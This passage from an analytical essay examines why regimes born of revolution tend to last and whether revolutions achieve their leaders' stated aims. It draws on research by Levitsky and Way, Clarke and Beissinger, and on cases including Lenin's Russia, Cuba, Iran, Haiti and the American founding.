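Of the nine regimes in the last row, Iran's and Cuba's have come under the heaviest pressure in 2026, and both remain in power in December. Iran's regime survived the killing of its supreme leader in February. The United States has been cutting off Cuba's oil supply since January, but Miguel Díaz-Canel was still president at the end of November (The Rio Times, *Cuba's Leader Says US Embargo Costs Lives*, 2026). The other seven regimes also appear to have survived. The list counts only the Taliban's first period in power, which ended in 2001, and not their return to power in Afghanistan in 2021.

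The gap between revolutionary and other autocracies could partly reflect differences in wealth or size. Lachapelle and colleagues compared regimes with similar income, growth, population and oil production, and found that a revolutionary regime was about 74 per cent less likely to fall in any given year. When they removed the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria), the reduction was about 53 per cent. When they also took account of whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman ruled, the reduction was 29 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

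That last test is harsh, because any group looks shorter-lived without its oldest members. A revolution may also create the ruling party that keeps the regime in power, and adjusting for the party would then hide part of the revolution's effect. Still, the result shows that the statistical case depends heavily on a handful of countries.

### How war can strengthen a new government

Levitsky and Way trace the long lives of these regimes to a chain of events that begins when they are weak. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the big cities, and Fidel Castro governed Cuba until 1965 without a formal ruling party. A cautious government in that position would look for allies, as Sukarno did in Indonesia when he tried to unite nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives. Revolutionaries usually make enemies instead. The Bolsheviks abolished private property and refused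 to pay Russia's foreign debts, while Castro's government ignored Soviet advice and tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America. Levitsky and Way attribute this largely to ideology, because people certain of eventual victory will take risks that a ruler who cared only about staying in office would avoid.

The enemies then fight back. Civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions. Britain, France, Japan and the United States supported the White Armies in Russia, and Iraq invaded Iran the year after the Shah fell. In China and Vietnam, much of the fighting came before the revolutionaries took national power, but Levitsky and Way think this earlier fighting had the same effects.

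Military defeat destroyed four of the new governments, in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Revolutionary governments that survive a war tend to emerge with a cohesive elite, a loyal army and no organised rivals, which protect them against splits at the top, coups and mass protest.

The elite holds together because leaving the leadership looks like treason when the regime is under siege. Trotsky had led the Red Army and despised Stalin, yet he pledged loyalty to the ruling group that had shut him out, when he might have beaten it. Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if few senior officials go over to the opposition in a crisis. By this measure, Stalin's and Mao's purges do not count against cohesion, and Levitsky and Way even take the lack of any split during the purges as evidence for it. But officials who expect to be shot for dissent will also keep quiet, so the measure does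 not distinguish loyalty from fear, though either may be enough to keep a regime in power.

The army stays loyal because the revolutionaries build it themselves, often after the old one has dissolved, and because the same people lead both the army and the party. The revolutionaries can also place political officers in every unit. When Kwame Nkrumah tried this in Ghana with an army he had not built, the officers' resistance contributed to the coup that removed him in 1966. Of the twenty revolutionary regimes, only Bolivia's and Guinea-Bissau's fell to their own soldiers. Lachapelle and colleagues estimate that coup attempts were about 43 per cent less likely in revolutionary regimes than in other autocracies.

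There is less evidence that revolutions produce unusually large armies than that they produce loyal ones. For six countries, Lachapelle and colleagues compared the size of the army after the revolution with a weighted average for similar countries that had not had a revolution. The army was clearly larger than that average only in Cuba. It was slightly larger in Rwanda, about the same size in Nicaragua, and somewhat smaller in China, Cambodia and Iran. China is a poor test, since it had been at war for years before 1949.

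Finally, war gives the new rulers an excuse and the means to destroy other organisations. The Bolsheviks eliminated the rival socialist parties during the civil war. In China, war and land reform broke the local gentry, the churches, the secret societies and the clan networks. Later opponents of these regimes had no union, church or landowning class to supply them with money and meeting places. In Nicaragua, the Sandinistas left the Catholic Church able to organise against them, and they lost power after eleven years.

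The governments of Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau scaled back their radical measures to avoid such a conflict, and Levitsky and Way argue that this left them with weaker foundations. If we sort the twenty regimes by the route they took, the thirty-year record looks like this:

| Route | Regimes | Passed thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Radical, destroyed in war | 4 | 0 |
| Radical, survived | 13 | 12 |
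| Scaled back | 3 | 1 |

A government choosing its policy does not know whether it will survive the war, so its odds come from combining the first two rows, which gives twelve in seventeen. That is still better than the one in three for cautious governments, but three cases are far too few to show that caution is the worse choice. Levitsky and Way call all three borderline cases of revolution.

Levitsky and Way find it plausible that Lenin, Mao, Castro and Khomeini pushed through radical measures that their governments might not otherwise have adopted. If so, these leaders helped their regimes last. They certainly wanted to stay in power, but it is doubtful that they steered their regimes to long lives, because their policies provoked wars that could easily have destroyed those regimes. Béla Kun in Hungary was just as committed an ideologue, but his government lasted less than five months.

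### Were the winners already strong?

Perhaps only well-organised movements survive such wars, and they would have ruled for a long time anyway. Suppose twenty revolutionary governments take power. Ten have strong organisations and would last thirty years if left in peace, and ten have weak ones and would not. War then destroys two of the strong governments and eight of the weak ones. Eight of the ten survivors, or 80 per cent, last thirty years, while only 50 per cent of the original twenty would have done so without a war. War therefore appears to make governments more durable, even though it has not strengthened any of them.

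Levitsky and Way reply that social revolutions happen where the state has collapsed or is very weak, which is a bad start for a lasting regime. This is a good answer to the objection that the revolutionaries inherited a strong state, but a weaker one to the objection about organisation, since a well-organised movement can take over a weak state.

Better evidence comes from movements that were weak when they won and grew strong afterwards. Castro's army grew from about 5,000 soldiers to 300,000 within a few years, as his government prepared for an American-backed invasion. Iran's revolutionaries had only a hastily gathered militia in 1979. The Revolutionary Guards grew out of the revolution and the eight-year war with Iraq, and they put down mass protests in 2009 and 2019. Strength that existed before the victory does not easily explain such growth. China, Vietnam and Yugoslavia fit either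 account, because in each the communists had built an army and beaten most of their rivals before they took power.

Geography may matter as well. All four governments that fell in war ruled small countries exposed to foreign armies, whereas Russia and China could lose huge areas and keep fighting. The statistical comparisons adjust for population and wealth but not for how well organised the revolutionaries were when they won. War probably strengthens many of the regimes that survive it, but part of the difference between 71 and 19 per cent must reflect which regimes were able to survive a war, and we cannot measure that part with these data.

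### When the old regime comes back

Most revolutions do not remake society, and the best evidence on these is the political scientist Killian Clarke's *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (2023). Clarke looked for counterrevolutions in the ten years after each of the 123 successful revolutions since 1900, armed and unarmed, in Beissinger's data. He counted irregular attempts to regain power, such as coups, invasions and uprisings, that people who had held office in the old regime led or joined. He did not count an old ruling party's return to power by winning an election.

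Clarke found 98 such challenges across 65 of the revolutions, and 22 succeeded. Nearly half of the new governments never faced a counterrevolution, and 18 per cent fell to one.

Challenges were about as common after violent revolutions as after nonviolent ones, but their chance of success was very different. After a nonviolent revolution, a challenge had about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with about 10 per cent after a very violent one. Clarke suspects that violence has two opposite effects on whether a challenge occurs: it makes the old elite more desperate to return and leaves it with fewer soldiers. Once a challenge begins, the new government's own forces matter most. Clarke recorded whether each government had come to power with an army, militia or guerrilla force of its own:

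| New government's forces | Revolutions | Fell to a counterrevolution |
|---|---|---|
| Had its own armed force | 63 | 5 (8%) |
| Had none | 60 | 17 (28%) |

Five of the 22 successful counterrevolutions, or 23 per cent, defeated governments that had their own forces, so Clarke goes too far in concluding that a counterrevolution can succeed almost only when the revolution was nonviolent. Two of the five involved far stronger foreign armies, Russia's in its second invasion of Chechnya in 1999 and the United States' in Afghanistan in 2001. A revolutionary army protects a government well against the remnants of the old regime, but much less well against a great power.

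Something else might explain both why some revolutionaries took up arms and why their governments were hard to overthrow. Clarke adjusted for several possible causes, including wealth, terrain and foreign sponsorship, and found that foreign sponsorship also strongly protected new governments. He argues that a hidden cause would probably have changed how often governments were challenged, and violence had no clear relation to the frequency of challenges. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a hidden cause such as a movement's discipline could mainly affect who wins those challenges.

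Violent revolutions are less likely to fall to counterrevolution, but unarmed campaigns still seem to have better overall prospects because they win more often. Clarke estimates that about 20 per cent of the least violent revolutions and 8 per cent of the most violent later fell to counterrevolution. Chenoweth puts the success rate at 51 per cent for unarmed campaigns and 26 per cent for armed ones. Together, these figures give an unarmed campaign about a 41 per cent chance of winning and avoiding a successful counterrevolution, and an armed campaign about 24 per cent. The calculation is rough because the datasets define their cases differently, but the difference in survival would have to be much larger to offset armed campaigns' lower success rate.

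Clarke's book *Return of Tyranny* (2025) extends the argument and puts more weight on what revolutionary leaders do after they win. He gave newer figures in an interview with Democracy Paradox, *Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies* (2025), saying that counterrevolutions reverse about 30 per cent of democratic revolutions but fewer than 10 per cent of leftist or ethnonationalist ones. He said the main reason for the difference is that democratic revolutionaries "don't have guns."

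Stanford CDDRL's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, a report on a seminar Clarke gave in November 2025, gives the number of revolutions in the data as 114 rather than 123. His 2023 statistical models also used 114, because nine cases lacked some of the data, but the two sets may not be identical. The newer percentages are therefore not evidence of a change over time. They imply that about 70 per cent of democratic revolutions were not reversed by a counterrevolution, though some of those governments became autocratic by other means.

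### Two revolutions in Cuba

Clarke compares two revolutions in Cuba to show how an army affects whether a revolutionary government lasts. In the summer of 1933, a bus drivers' strike grew into a general strike against President Gerardo Machado. Police killed about twenty demonstrators, the protests spread, and Machado fled on 12 August. The moderates wanted a former ambassador, Carlos Manuel de Céspedes, to succeed him. Radical students allied with junior soldiers led by a sergeant, Fulgencio Batista, and together they put a professor, Ramón Grau, in office instead.

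Grau's government had no armed force of its own and depended on the army that Machado had expanded, which Batista now commanded. In November it needed that army to put down a revolt by the moderates. Antonio Guiteras, the leading radical in the government, began to build a separate armed force that month, but he started too late. As the government lost popular support, Batista won over the moderates and the United States. He told Grau to resign in January 1934, after about a hundred days in office.

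Whether this was a counterrevolution is debatable, since Batista owed his command to the upheaval and did not restore Machado. It is a clearer example of a civilian government losing power because it depended on soldiers it did not control.

Batista was again in power when Castro's guerrillas began their war against him in the 1950s. They still numbered fewer than a thousand in 1958, against an army of 30,000, but that army was corrupt and many of its soldiers deserted. After Batista fled at the start of 1959, Castro dissolved what remained of the army, put senior officers on trial and built a new force around the guerrillas. He replaced three quarters of the cabinet within a year. By the early 1960s military spending had risen from 2.3 to 7.6 per cent of national income.

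In August 1959 the new government broke up a plot organised from the Dominican Republic, and over several years it wore down a rebellion in the Escambray mountains. In April 1961 it defeated about 1,400 American-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs in less than 72 hours.

Comparing one country with itself removes many, but not all, differences of culture and history. Clarke considers whether Soviet protection explains Castro's survival, and answers that the alliance mostly took shape after the Bay of Pigs. American restraint is harder to rule out as an explanation. President Kennedy did not send American troops to rescue the invasion, and the Taliban's fall in 2001 suggests that Castro's army might not have saved him if Kennedy had sent them.

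### Crowds as a substitute for an army

A revolution without an army can defend itself if its supporters are willing to return to the streets. In Venezuela, a largely unarmed uprising overthrew the military ruler Marcos Pérez Jiménez in January 1958. When officers tried to take power back later that year, the new leaders called hundreds of thousands of people into the streets, and the generals backed down. The main parties then agreed to share power and respect the coming election, so the officers could not easily turn one party against another.

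Egypt's revolutionaries began with a similar advantage. Mass protest forced out Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, and further protests restrained the generals for a while. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won the presidency in 2012. According to Clarke, Morsi tried to appease the army, discouraged protest and decided he could govern without the secular parties that had fought beside the Brotherhood. The economy did badly, and many secular Egyptians feared a new authoritarian government. In 2013 a movement called Tamarod drew huge crowds to protest against Morsi, including people who had protested against Mubarak. The defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, then removed Morsi in a coup.

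Clarke advises democratic revolutionaries to preserve their ability to mobilise rather than demobilise quickly to reassure the old elite. Egypt only partly supports this advice, because its people were still mobilised in 2013 and the army made use of that mobilisation. Morsi's greater problem was that the coalition had split, so the crowds that had once protected the revolution no longer wanted to protect him. It is uncertain whether a different president could have held the coalition together. Morsi's choices seem to have mattered more than they would have if the army had been loyal, since his government had little else to rely on.

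### A lasting regime and its founders

Beissinger finds that the governments of urban civic revolutions are generally less durable than those of social revolutions. Even the longest-lived regimes often did little for the people who founded them. Levitsky and Way date Mexico's revolutionary regime from 1915 to 2000, the longest span on their list. Its first leader, Venustiano Carranza, was killed in 1920 as he fled the capital after his former generals rebelled.

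Some of the advantages that war leaves behind also last longer than others. Levitsky and Way find that the leaders' sense of a shared cause fades first, as the threat recedes and the revolutionary generation dies. Later leaders stay for their careers more than for the cause. The police and the party's control of the army last much longer, so the regime can continue without the founders' convictions.

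Iran shows that a regime can move far from its founder's design without falling. Khomeini built the Islamic Republic around a supreme leader, a senior cleric with the final say. According to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026), American and Israeli strikes killed the second supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him eight days later. Mojtaba has issued written messages but has not appeared in public since. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reports that six men, most of them with careers in the Revolutionary Guards or the army, now make the main decisions together. Some restaurants in Tehran serve French wine, and the daughters of some officials go out with their hair uncovered. The regime has survived Ali Khamenei's death and a war with two stronger countries, but no cleric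 is visibly exercising the authority that Khomeini gave the supreme leader.

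## Do revolutions achieve what their leaders said they wanted?

Successful revolutions usually deliver some of what their leaders promised, but seldom the system those leaders described. They have done best with aims such as winning independence from a foreign ruler or breaking up large estates. They have often failed to make the state more honest or to hand its work over to ordinary citizens.

### How to score a promise

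Holbo (2013), in *Does anyone ever get the revolution they asked for?*, separates two questions that people often confuse, whether revolutionaries got the institutions they asked for and whether those institutions turned out well. If revolutionaries abolish private property so that everyone will flourish, and nobody flourishes, Holbo still counts them as having got what they asked for. This rule is sensible because nearly every revolutionary hopes to make people happier, and nearly every revolution would fail if that were the test.

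Researchers should take leaders' goals from documents written before the victory, because winners tend to describe whatever happened as what they always wanted. Even then, the answer can depend on which documents they use. In lectures he gave in 1970, Khomeini argued that senior Islamic jurists should govern. In interviews near Paris in late 1978, he told foreign journalists that clerics would not run the government. The Iranian constitution of December 1979 put the plan from his lectures into effect, contrary to what he had told the journalists.

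The researcher also has to choose when to judge the outcome. One commenter on Holbo's post observed that the French revolutionaries of 1789 got very nearly the institutions they wanted if we judge by 1789, but that the answer changes if we judge by 1791, 1793 or 1795. Holbo would judge soon after the revolution. Waiting a few years seems fairer, since new rulers need time to act, but after several decades the outcome will mostly reflect other people's choices.

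Finally, some of the change that follows a revolution might have happened without it. Suppose experts rate a country's civil liberties at 30 out of 100 before a revolution and at 50 five years after it. Over the same years, a similar country without a revolution goes from 30 to 42. The best estimate of the revolution's effect is then 8 points, not 20. To estimate how much of that effect was due to the leader, we would also need some idea of what a different leader would have done.

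### Results across many revolutions

In *The Revolutionary City*, Beissinger made comparisons of this kind using his 345 revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014. He took expert ratings of corruption, civil liberties, political killing, the rule of law and government accountability from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on aspects of democracy. He also used figures on economic growth and income inequality. For most of these measures, he compared countries that had successful revolutions with matched countries that had been similar beforehand. For corruption and income inequality, he compared successful revolutions with failed ones.

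Beissinger told Laczó that social revolutions excelled at creating political order and brought high levels of social equality, but that political freedom fell enormously and political killing rose. By this account, revolutionaries who had promised both equality and freedom, as many socialists did, achieved only the first of these aims.

Urban civic revolutions had nearly the opposite results. Political freedom and government accountability were better than under the old regime, but in the first several years they generally remained below the average for even minimally defined electoral democracies, and they tended to decline afterwards. Corruption stayed almost the same as before the revolution, and was almost the same as in countries where an urban civic revolution had failed.

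That is a serious failure, because corruption was one of the main reasons people took part. Beissinger used surveys from four such revolutions, two in Ukraine and one each in Egypt and Tunisia. In *What does revolution mean in the 21st century*, an interview with Chris Maisano of the magazine Jacobin, he said that most participants cared chiefly about corruption and economic problems, and that only about a quarter to a third took part for political and civil liberties. These revolutions therefore did more to achieve the minority's aims than the majority's.

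Beissinger explains the pattern by how each kind of revolution wins. An urban civic revolution has to fill a square within days, so it accepts anyone who wants the ruler gone and keeps its demands few. Its leaders then take over the old state with its corrupt relationships intact, and they depend on allies who agree on little. Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 brought up to a million people onto the streets of Kyiv and lasted 17 days. The winning coalition soon split, and Viktor Yanukovych, whose fraudulent victory had set off the protests, was elected president in 2010. Social revolutionaries more often fought for years, which gave them time to select committed members and teach them an ideology. The long fight made them able to transform society, but it also helped make them dangerous to anyone who disagreed.

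The economic results were disappointing too. Beissinger told the podcast Democracy Paradox that urban civic revolutions do little direct damage to the economy, but that growth then tends to stagnate, largely because the corruption persists.

All these results depend on how revolutions are grouped. In *What's New in Revolutions?*, a review of Beissinger's book, Tarrow doubts that the line between social and urban civic revolutions is so clear. He points to Tunisia, where the protests began with economic demands in the interior and became an urban civic revolution only as they neared the capital. Tunisia's revolution was less successful when judged by the first protesters' economic demands than when judged as a revolt against a dictator.

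### Obstacles beyond the border

Yao and Delatolla (2024) argue in *The Limits of Modern Revolutions* that most aims for social change go unmet for two reasons. First, revolutionaries capture a national state, but many of the forces behind their grievances, such as trade, debt and great-power rivalry, cross borders. Second, people take to the streets inspired by stories of quick and complete change, but rebuilding institutions is slow and frustrating, so supporters lose heart.

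The main case is Haiti, where about 500,000 enslaved people worked the plantations of France's richest colony when the revolt began in 1791. Toussaint Louverture's constitution of 1801 abolished slavery and declared that the law was the same for everyone. Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared independence from France in 1804, and his constitution of 1805 barred white people from owning land. Independence and abolition both lasted. But Louverture and Dessalines each used the military to force peasants to work on plantations. Divisions between black and mixed-race Haitians also persisted, and Dessalines's own soldiers killed him in 1806.

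The Atlantic powers shunned the new country. In 1825 France imposed a debt of 150 million francs, which it cut to 60 million in 1838. Haiti borrowed from French banks to pay it and did not finish paying until 1947. The debt is strong evidence that outsiders restricted what Haitians could do with their freedom. But it cannot explain the forced labour, which Louverture had introduced more than twenty years earlier. Fear of a French invasion and the need for exports to pay for an army explain that policy better.

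Yao and Delatolla's other cases are Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 and Ukraine's Orange Revolution, two of the "colour revolutions" against post-communist governments. In both countries the new leaders had served in the old regime, Russia kept up its pressure, and reform fell short of what protesters had demanded. Yet Yao and Delatolla concede that both movements broadly met their goals of liberal democracy and closer ties with the West. They regard the success as limited, partly because the movements reproduced an existing Western model. A Georgian who wanted honest elections and a European future would have had no reason to object to that. Georgia also did better on corruption than the average for Beissinger's cases. President Mikheil Saakashvili dismissed almost the whole traffic police and sharply reduced everyday bribery, though in its later years his government put pressure on the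 media and the courts.

Yao and Delatolla say their cases are illustrative, not representative. Their claim that revolutionary objectives almost never stop at national borders is also open to dispute. *Strategic acquiescence* (2026), in the European Journal of International Relations, argues that all revolutionaries want to remake their own country but only some want to transform the world beyond it. Those who focus on their own country make fewer promises that depend on other governments, although other governments may still interfere, as the Haitian debt shows.

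### Lenin's promises and the Soviet state of 1922

Few revolutionaries have written down their intentions as clearly as Lenin did in *The State and Revolution* (1918). He wrote it in August and September 1917, a few weeks before he took power. His April Theses of the same year, reprinted in the collection *On Participation*, make some of the same promises and also call for the confiscation of all landed estates and the nationalisation of land. The end of 1922 is a fair date to judge these promises because the civil war was nearly over, Lenin had governed for five years, and Stalin did not yet control the state.

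| What Lenin promised in 1917 | What existed at the end of 1922 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The armed people replace the standing army | A conscript Red Army, with former tsarist officers among its commanders | Broken |
| No police force standing above the people | A professional police and a political police, the GPU | Broken |
| Voters elect all officials and can recall them at any time | Elections without free competition, and a party secretariat that assigned officials to posts | Broken |
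| Officials earn no more than a workman | A pay ceiling for party members, with higher pay for specialists | Partly kept |
| Everyone takes a turn at administration | A large body of full-time officials, many of them from the old regime | Broken |
| The state confiscates the estates and nationalises the land | Both done, with peasant households farming nearly all the land | Kept |
| The state begins to wither away | A one-party state with a wider reach than the tsar's | Moving the other way |

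Lenin did try to keep some of the broken promises. He had said that electing officials, making them subject to recall and paying them workmen's wages were simple and self-evident measures. In December 1917 his government decreed a right of recall and limited its ministers' pay to 500 roubles a month, and in May 1918 he reprimanded his office manager for raising Lenin's salary to 800. But by then he had decided that Russia could not do without its engineers and other experts. In April 1918 he openly told his party that paying them high salaries was a step backwards from the party's principles.

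The usual defence of Lenin, that the civil war forced him to act as he did, is largely convincing for the army but less so for the police and the elections. Germany was advancing in February 1918, and the Bolsheviks would probably have lost the civil war with a volunteer militia. But Lenin's government set up the Cheka, the political police that later became the GPU, in December 1917. It dispersed the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918, after the Bolsheviks had won only about a quarter of the vote. Both happened before large-scale fighting began in the early summer.

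The one promise Lenin kept was to give the peasants land, and he deserves little credit for it. Peasants had been seizing estates throughout 1917, and Lenin took the details of his land decree from demands that the rival Socialist Revolutionaries had collected in the villages. Almost any government that wanted the peasants' support would have had to accept the seizures.

Lenin predicted that the state would eventually wither away. Following Marx, he expected a transition between capitalism and communism, but he set no date for its end, so the existence of the Soviet state in 1922 does not disprove his long-term forecast. He was wrong, however, to write that the workers' state would start to wither at once.

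By 1922 Lenin was saying much of this himself. He told the party congress in March that "the machine refused to obey the hand that guided it", and compared the state to a car that would not go where its driver steered. He had wanted to smash the old state, but in November he complained to the Communist International that the Bolsheviks had taken over its machinery and that it often worked against them.

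Lenin was much more accurate in another work from 1917, *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?*, which he wrote a few weeks before he took power. He argued that if 130,000 landowners had been able to rule Russia, 240,000 Bolsheviks could do it too. He understood how a disciplined minority could hold power, but he was badly mistaken about how soon everyone else could share in it.

### The second thoughts of the American founders

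The leaders of the American Revolution agreed on independence and a republic, and they got both. They agreed much less about how the new government should work. Their first attempt, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in 1781 and gave Congress no power to tax. The Constitution replaced them in 1789.

The political theorist Dennis Rasmussen (2021), in *Fears of a Setting Sun*, examined what the founders thought of that second system in later life. He found that most of the leading ones came to expect that it would fail, for four different reasons:

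- George Washington despaired over political parties. In 1783 he had urged Americans to put aside their local prejudices. In 1799 he complained that a party could put up a broomstick as its candidate and still get all its supporters' votes.
- Alexander Hamilton thought the federal government too weak. In 1802 he called the Constitution a "frail and worthless fabric".
- John Adams, who had written in 1776 that a republic depends on the virtue of its citizens, decided that Americans did not have enough of it.
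- Thomas Jefferson feared that the quarrel over slavery would break the country in two. In 1820 he wrote that the sacrifices of the generation of 1776 would prove useless.

James Madison, who outlived them all, remained hopeful until his death in 1836. Rasmussen thinks this was partly because Madison had expected less of politics from the start.

The founders' disappointment is better evidence about their hopes than about the institutions, which have lasted more than two centuries. Hamilton wanted a stronger national government than he got, and Jefferson for most of his career wanted a weaker one, so no constitution could have satisfied both. Washington was probably wrong to think the republic could do without parties, since no large democracy has managed it. Jefferson's fear was the most accurate, since civil war began in 1861 over slavery, a question the founders had postponed because they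 could not agree on it.

This makes it hard to say that any one of them steered the result. Together they set up a republic that might well not have existed otherwise, and each also helped create something he did not want.

### Goals that revolutionaries reached

Revolutions achieve national independence more reliably than their other goals, because it is a clear goal and is met as soon as the old ruler leaves. When the FLN began its war against France on 1 November 1954, it issued a proclamation promising an independent Algeria and a democratic state that would respect fundamental freedoms. Algeria became independent in July 1962, but its 1963 constitution made the FLN the only legal party. Algeria might have become independent anyway, since France gave up Morocco and Tunisia in 1956 and most of its other African colonies in 1960. But Algeria had about a million European settlers, and French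 governments regarded it as part of France, so without the war independence would probably have come considerably later.

Land reform has often succeeded too, though not always for the people who first demanded it. In Mexico, Emiliano Zapata's Plan of Ayala of 1911 called for the return of land to the villages. Government troops killed Zapata in 1919, and the largest redistribution came in the 1930s under President Lázaro Cárdenas. In Russia and China, peasants received land but later lost control of it. Stalin forced Russian peasants into collective farms from 1929, and Mao's government did the same in China in the 1950s. The Chinese government seems to have kept its promise of land by 1952 but withdrawn it by 1958.

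Revolutions also changed who owned land in countries that never had a revolution. Beissinger and Maisano discuss how communist revolutions removed the landed upper class from about a third of the world, while governments elsewhere redistributed land to make revolution less likely. This makes it harder to measure a revolution's effect by comparing the country with similar ones. If fear of revolution leads those similar countries to reform too, a researcher will find a small difference and wrongly conclude that the revolution had little effect.

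A family that loses its land still keeps some of its advantages. During China's land reform, the Communist Party gave each rural family a class label, such as landlord, rich peasant or poor peasant. *Persistence Through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror et al., 2020) combined archival records of the reform with modern census and household surveys to compare the descendants of landlords and rich peasants, the old elite, with those of other families over three generations.

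The old elite's lead disappeared in the generation that grew up under Mao but returned in the next. People whose grandparents had belonged to the elite earned 16 per cent more than others and had completed about 11 per cent more years of schooling. Inherited land cannot explain this, because the party had confiscated it. Alesina and colleagues found signs that families had passed on skills and attitudes, including a stronger belief in hard work, and that networks of relatives had survived. The revolution still had a lasting effect, because a gap of 16 per cent is far smaller than the one between a landlord and a landless labourer in 1940. But Mao suppressed the old hierarchy for only about a generation, when he had wanted to end it for good.

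The Meiji Restoration of 1868 is often cited as a case of leaders getting what they wanted. It falls outside the definition of revolution used here, because a group of samurai overthrew Japan's military government without mass mobilisation from below, but they changed society as much as most revolutions do. The new government's Charter Oath, issued in the emperor's name in April 1868, promised deliberative assemblies, an end to "evil customs" and a search for knowledge throughout the world. Within ten years the government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and sent missions to study Europe and America. Japan had a constitution by 1889 and was free of the unequal treaties by 1911.

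This is an impressive record, but the leaders' goals had changed. In the early 1860s many of these men had fought under a slogan that called for expelling the foreigners, and they gave that up when they saw that Western warships made it impossible. Few of them had set out to abolish the samurai class. Saigō Takamori, one of the Restoration's chief commanders, died in 1877 leading a samurai rebellion against the government he had helped to create. The leaders who succeeded kept the aim of a strong and independent Japan and were willing to change nearly everything else.

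The results of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe were close to what some opposition leaders had asked for and far from what others had. On 26 November 1989, Czechoslovakia's Civic Forum, the movement around the playwright Václav Havel, called for the rule of law, free elections, a market economy and a place in Europe. Free elections followed in June 1990. The country split in 1993, although Havel had wanted to keep it together, and both successor states joined the European Union in 2004.

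In East Germany, many of the dissidents who organised the first protests hoped for a reformed socialist state that would remain separate from West Germany, but the voters wanted unification. The alliance of the main dissident groups won 2.9 per cent in the election of March 1990, and East Germany united with West Germany that October. In Poland, the Solidarity movement adopted a programme in 1981 that put workers' self-management at the centre of the economy, but the government it led from 1989 introduced a rapid change to capitalism.

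Unlike Lenin, the Czechoslovak leaders were copying institutions that already worked in neighboring countries, and the richest countries nearby wanted them to succeed. They also had their chance largely because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided not to send Soviet troops. The international order helped this revolution meet its goals, which fits Yao and Delatolla's general point that outside forces matter, but not their emphasis on how those forces obstruct revolutions.

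### Why results depart from plans

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why people misjudge the results of their actions. Merton argued that they may know too little, or assume that what worked before will work again. They may also want one result so badly that they ignore the others, or follow a moral principle regardless of its effects. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. The forecast encouraged workers to form unions, which helped to prevent that poverty.

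The Bolsheviks' attempt to secure grain by force led peasants to grow less of it. The government needed grain for the army and the cities, so from 1918 armed detachments took what they regarded as the peasants' surplus. Peasants who expected to lose any surplus planted less. Together with war and drought, this led to the famine of 1921 and 1922, which killed millions of people. In March 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax and allowed peasants to sell what they had left after paying it, which restored part of the market he had meant to abolish.

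Merton's list is more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting one. Any disappointing outcome will fit at least one of his causes, and he gave no way to estimate how often plans fail.

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, made a bolder prediction. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied the German Social Democrats, who were as committed to equality as any large party of the time, and found a small group of officials in charge. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in meetings, so it appoints full-time leaders. They learn skills members lack, and they control the money, the newspapers and the agenda. Most members are busy or grateful and let them run the party. In time the leaders come to value the organisation that employs them more than its founding goals. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

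If he was right, nobody could have kept the promise of *The State and Revolution*, because a party disciplined enough to win power was already one that would not give it up. The Bolsheviks fit his description closely. In 1921 they banned organised factions within their own party, and over the next two years the party's central office assigned thousands of officials to posts that were formally elective.

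But the iron law of oligarchy does not always hold. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes the American printers' union, where two internal parties had competed for decades and regularly voted each other out. Its members had similar incomes and saw each other often outside work, and its local branches were older than the national union and guarded their independence. These conditions are uncommon in any organisation, and especially unlikely in a revolutionary party that has just fought a war.

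### Has any revolution produced the system its makers planned?

Some revolutions have achieved what their leaders said they wanted, if it is enough for the main institutions to be in place within ten years. Some sceptics hold that none ever has, which is true if every detail must match, but no large project of any kind would meet that standard. Czechoslovakia's revolutionaries got the elected government and market economy they had asked for. Iran is stronger evidence against the sceptics, because Khomeini was not copying a neighbour. He described rule by an Islamic jurist nine years before the revolution, and then held that office himself until he died. Even so, he had said little in his lectures about how such a state would work from day to day, and much of the constitution followed ordinary republican models, with a president and an elected parliament.

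It is easier to defend the narrower claim that revolutionaries rarely manage to build an untried system in detail. Lenin's plan for a state without professional officials is the clearest failure. The Americans of 1776 also had to replace their first national government within a few years, and they succeeded partly because they were willing to replace it.

Defenders of revolution reply that ordinary reform may do no better. Beissinger says that nobody has counted reform movements as carefully as revolutions, so he cannot tell which meets its goals more often. The nearest thing to such a count is in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), for which the sociologist William Gamson sampled 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, including unions, reform societies and radical parties. He recorded whether each group won new advantages for the people it represented, during its campaign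 or in the fifteen years after it ended.

Of the 53 groups, 26 won new advantages (49 per cent). Groups with modest aims did far better than those with radical ones. Of the 16 groups that wanted to displace their opponents, only one won new advantages (6 per cent), compared with 25 of the 37 willing to leave their opponents in place (68 per cent). The aim may not have caused the whole difference, since groups that want to remove their opponents may also be smaller or more hated. When Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980, he found that a group's organisation and tactics made little difference once he excluded the groups that wanted to displace their opponents, and that successes tended to come during national crises. His findings are further reason to be cautious about crediting leaders, even in peaceful campaigns.

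Elected governments do better still. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues checked more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries. Many of the parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their promises, though parties in coalitions kept fewer than those governing alone. Beissinger found much the same difficulty with coalitions after urban civic revolutions.

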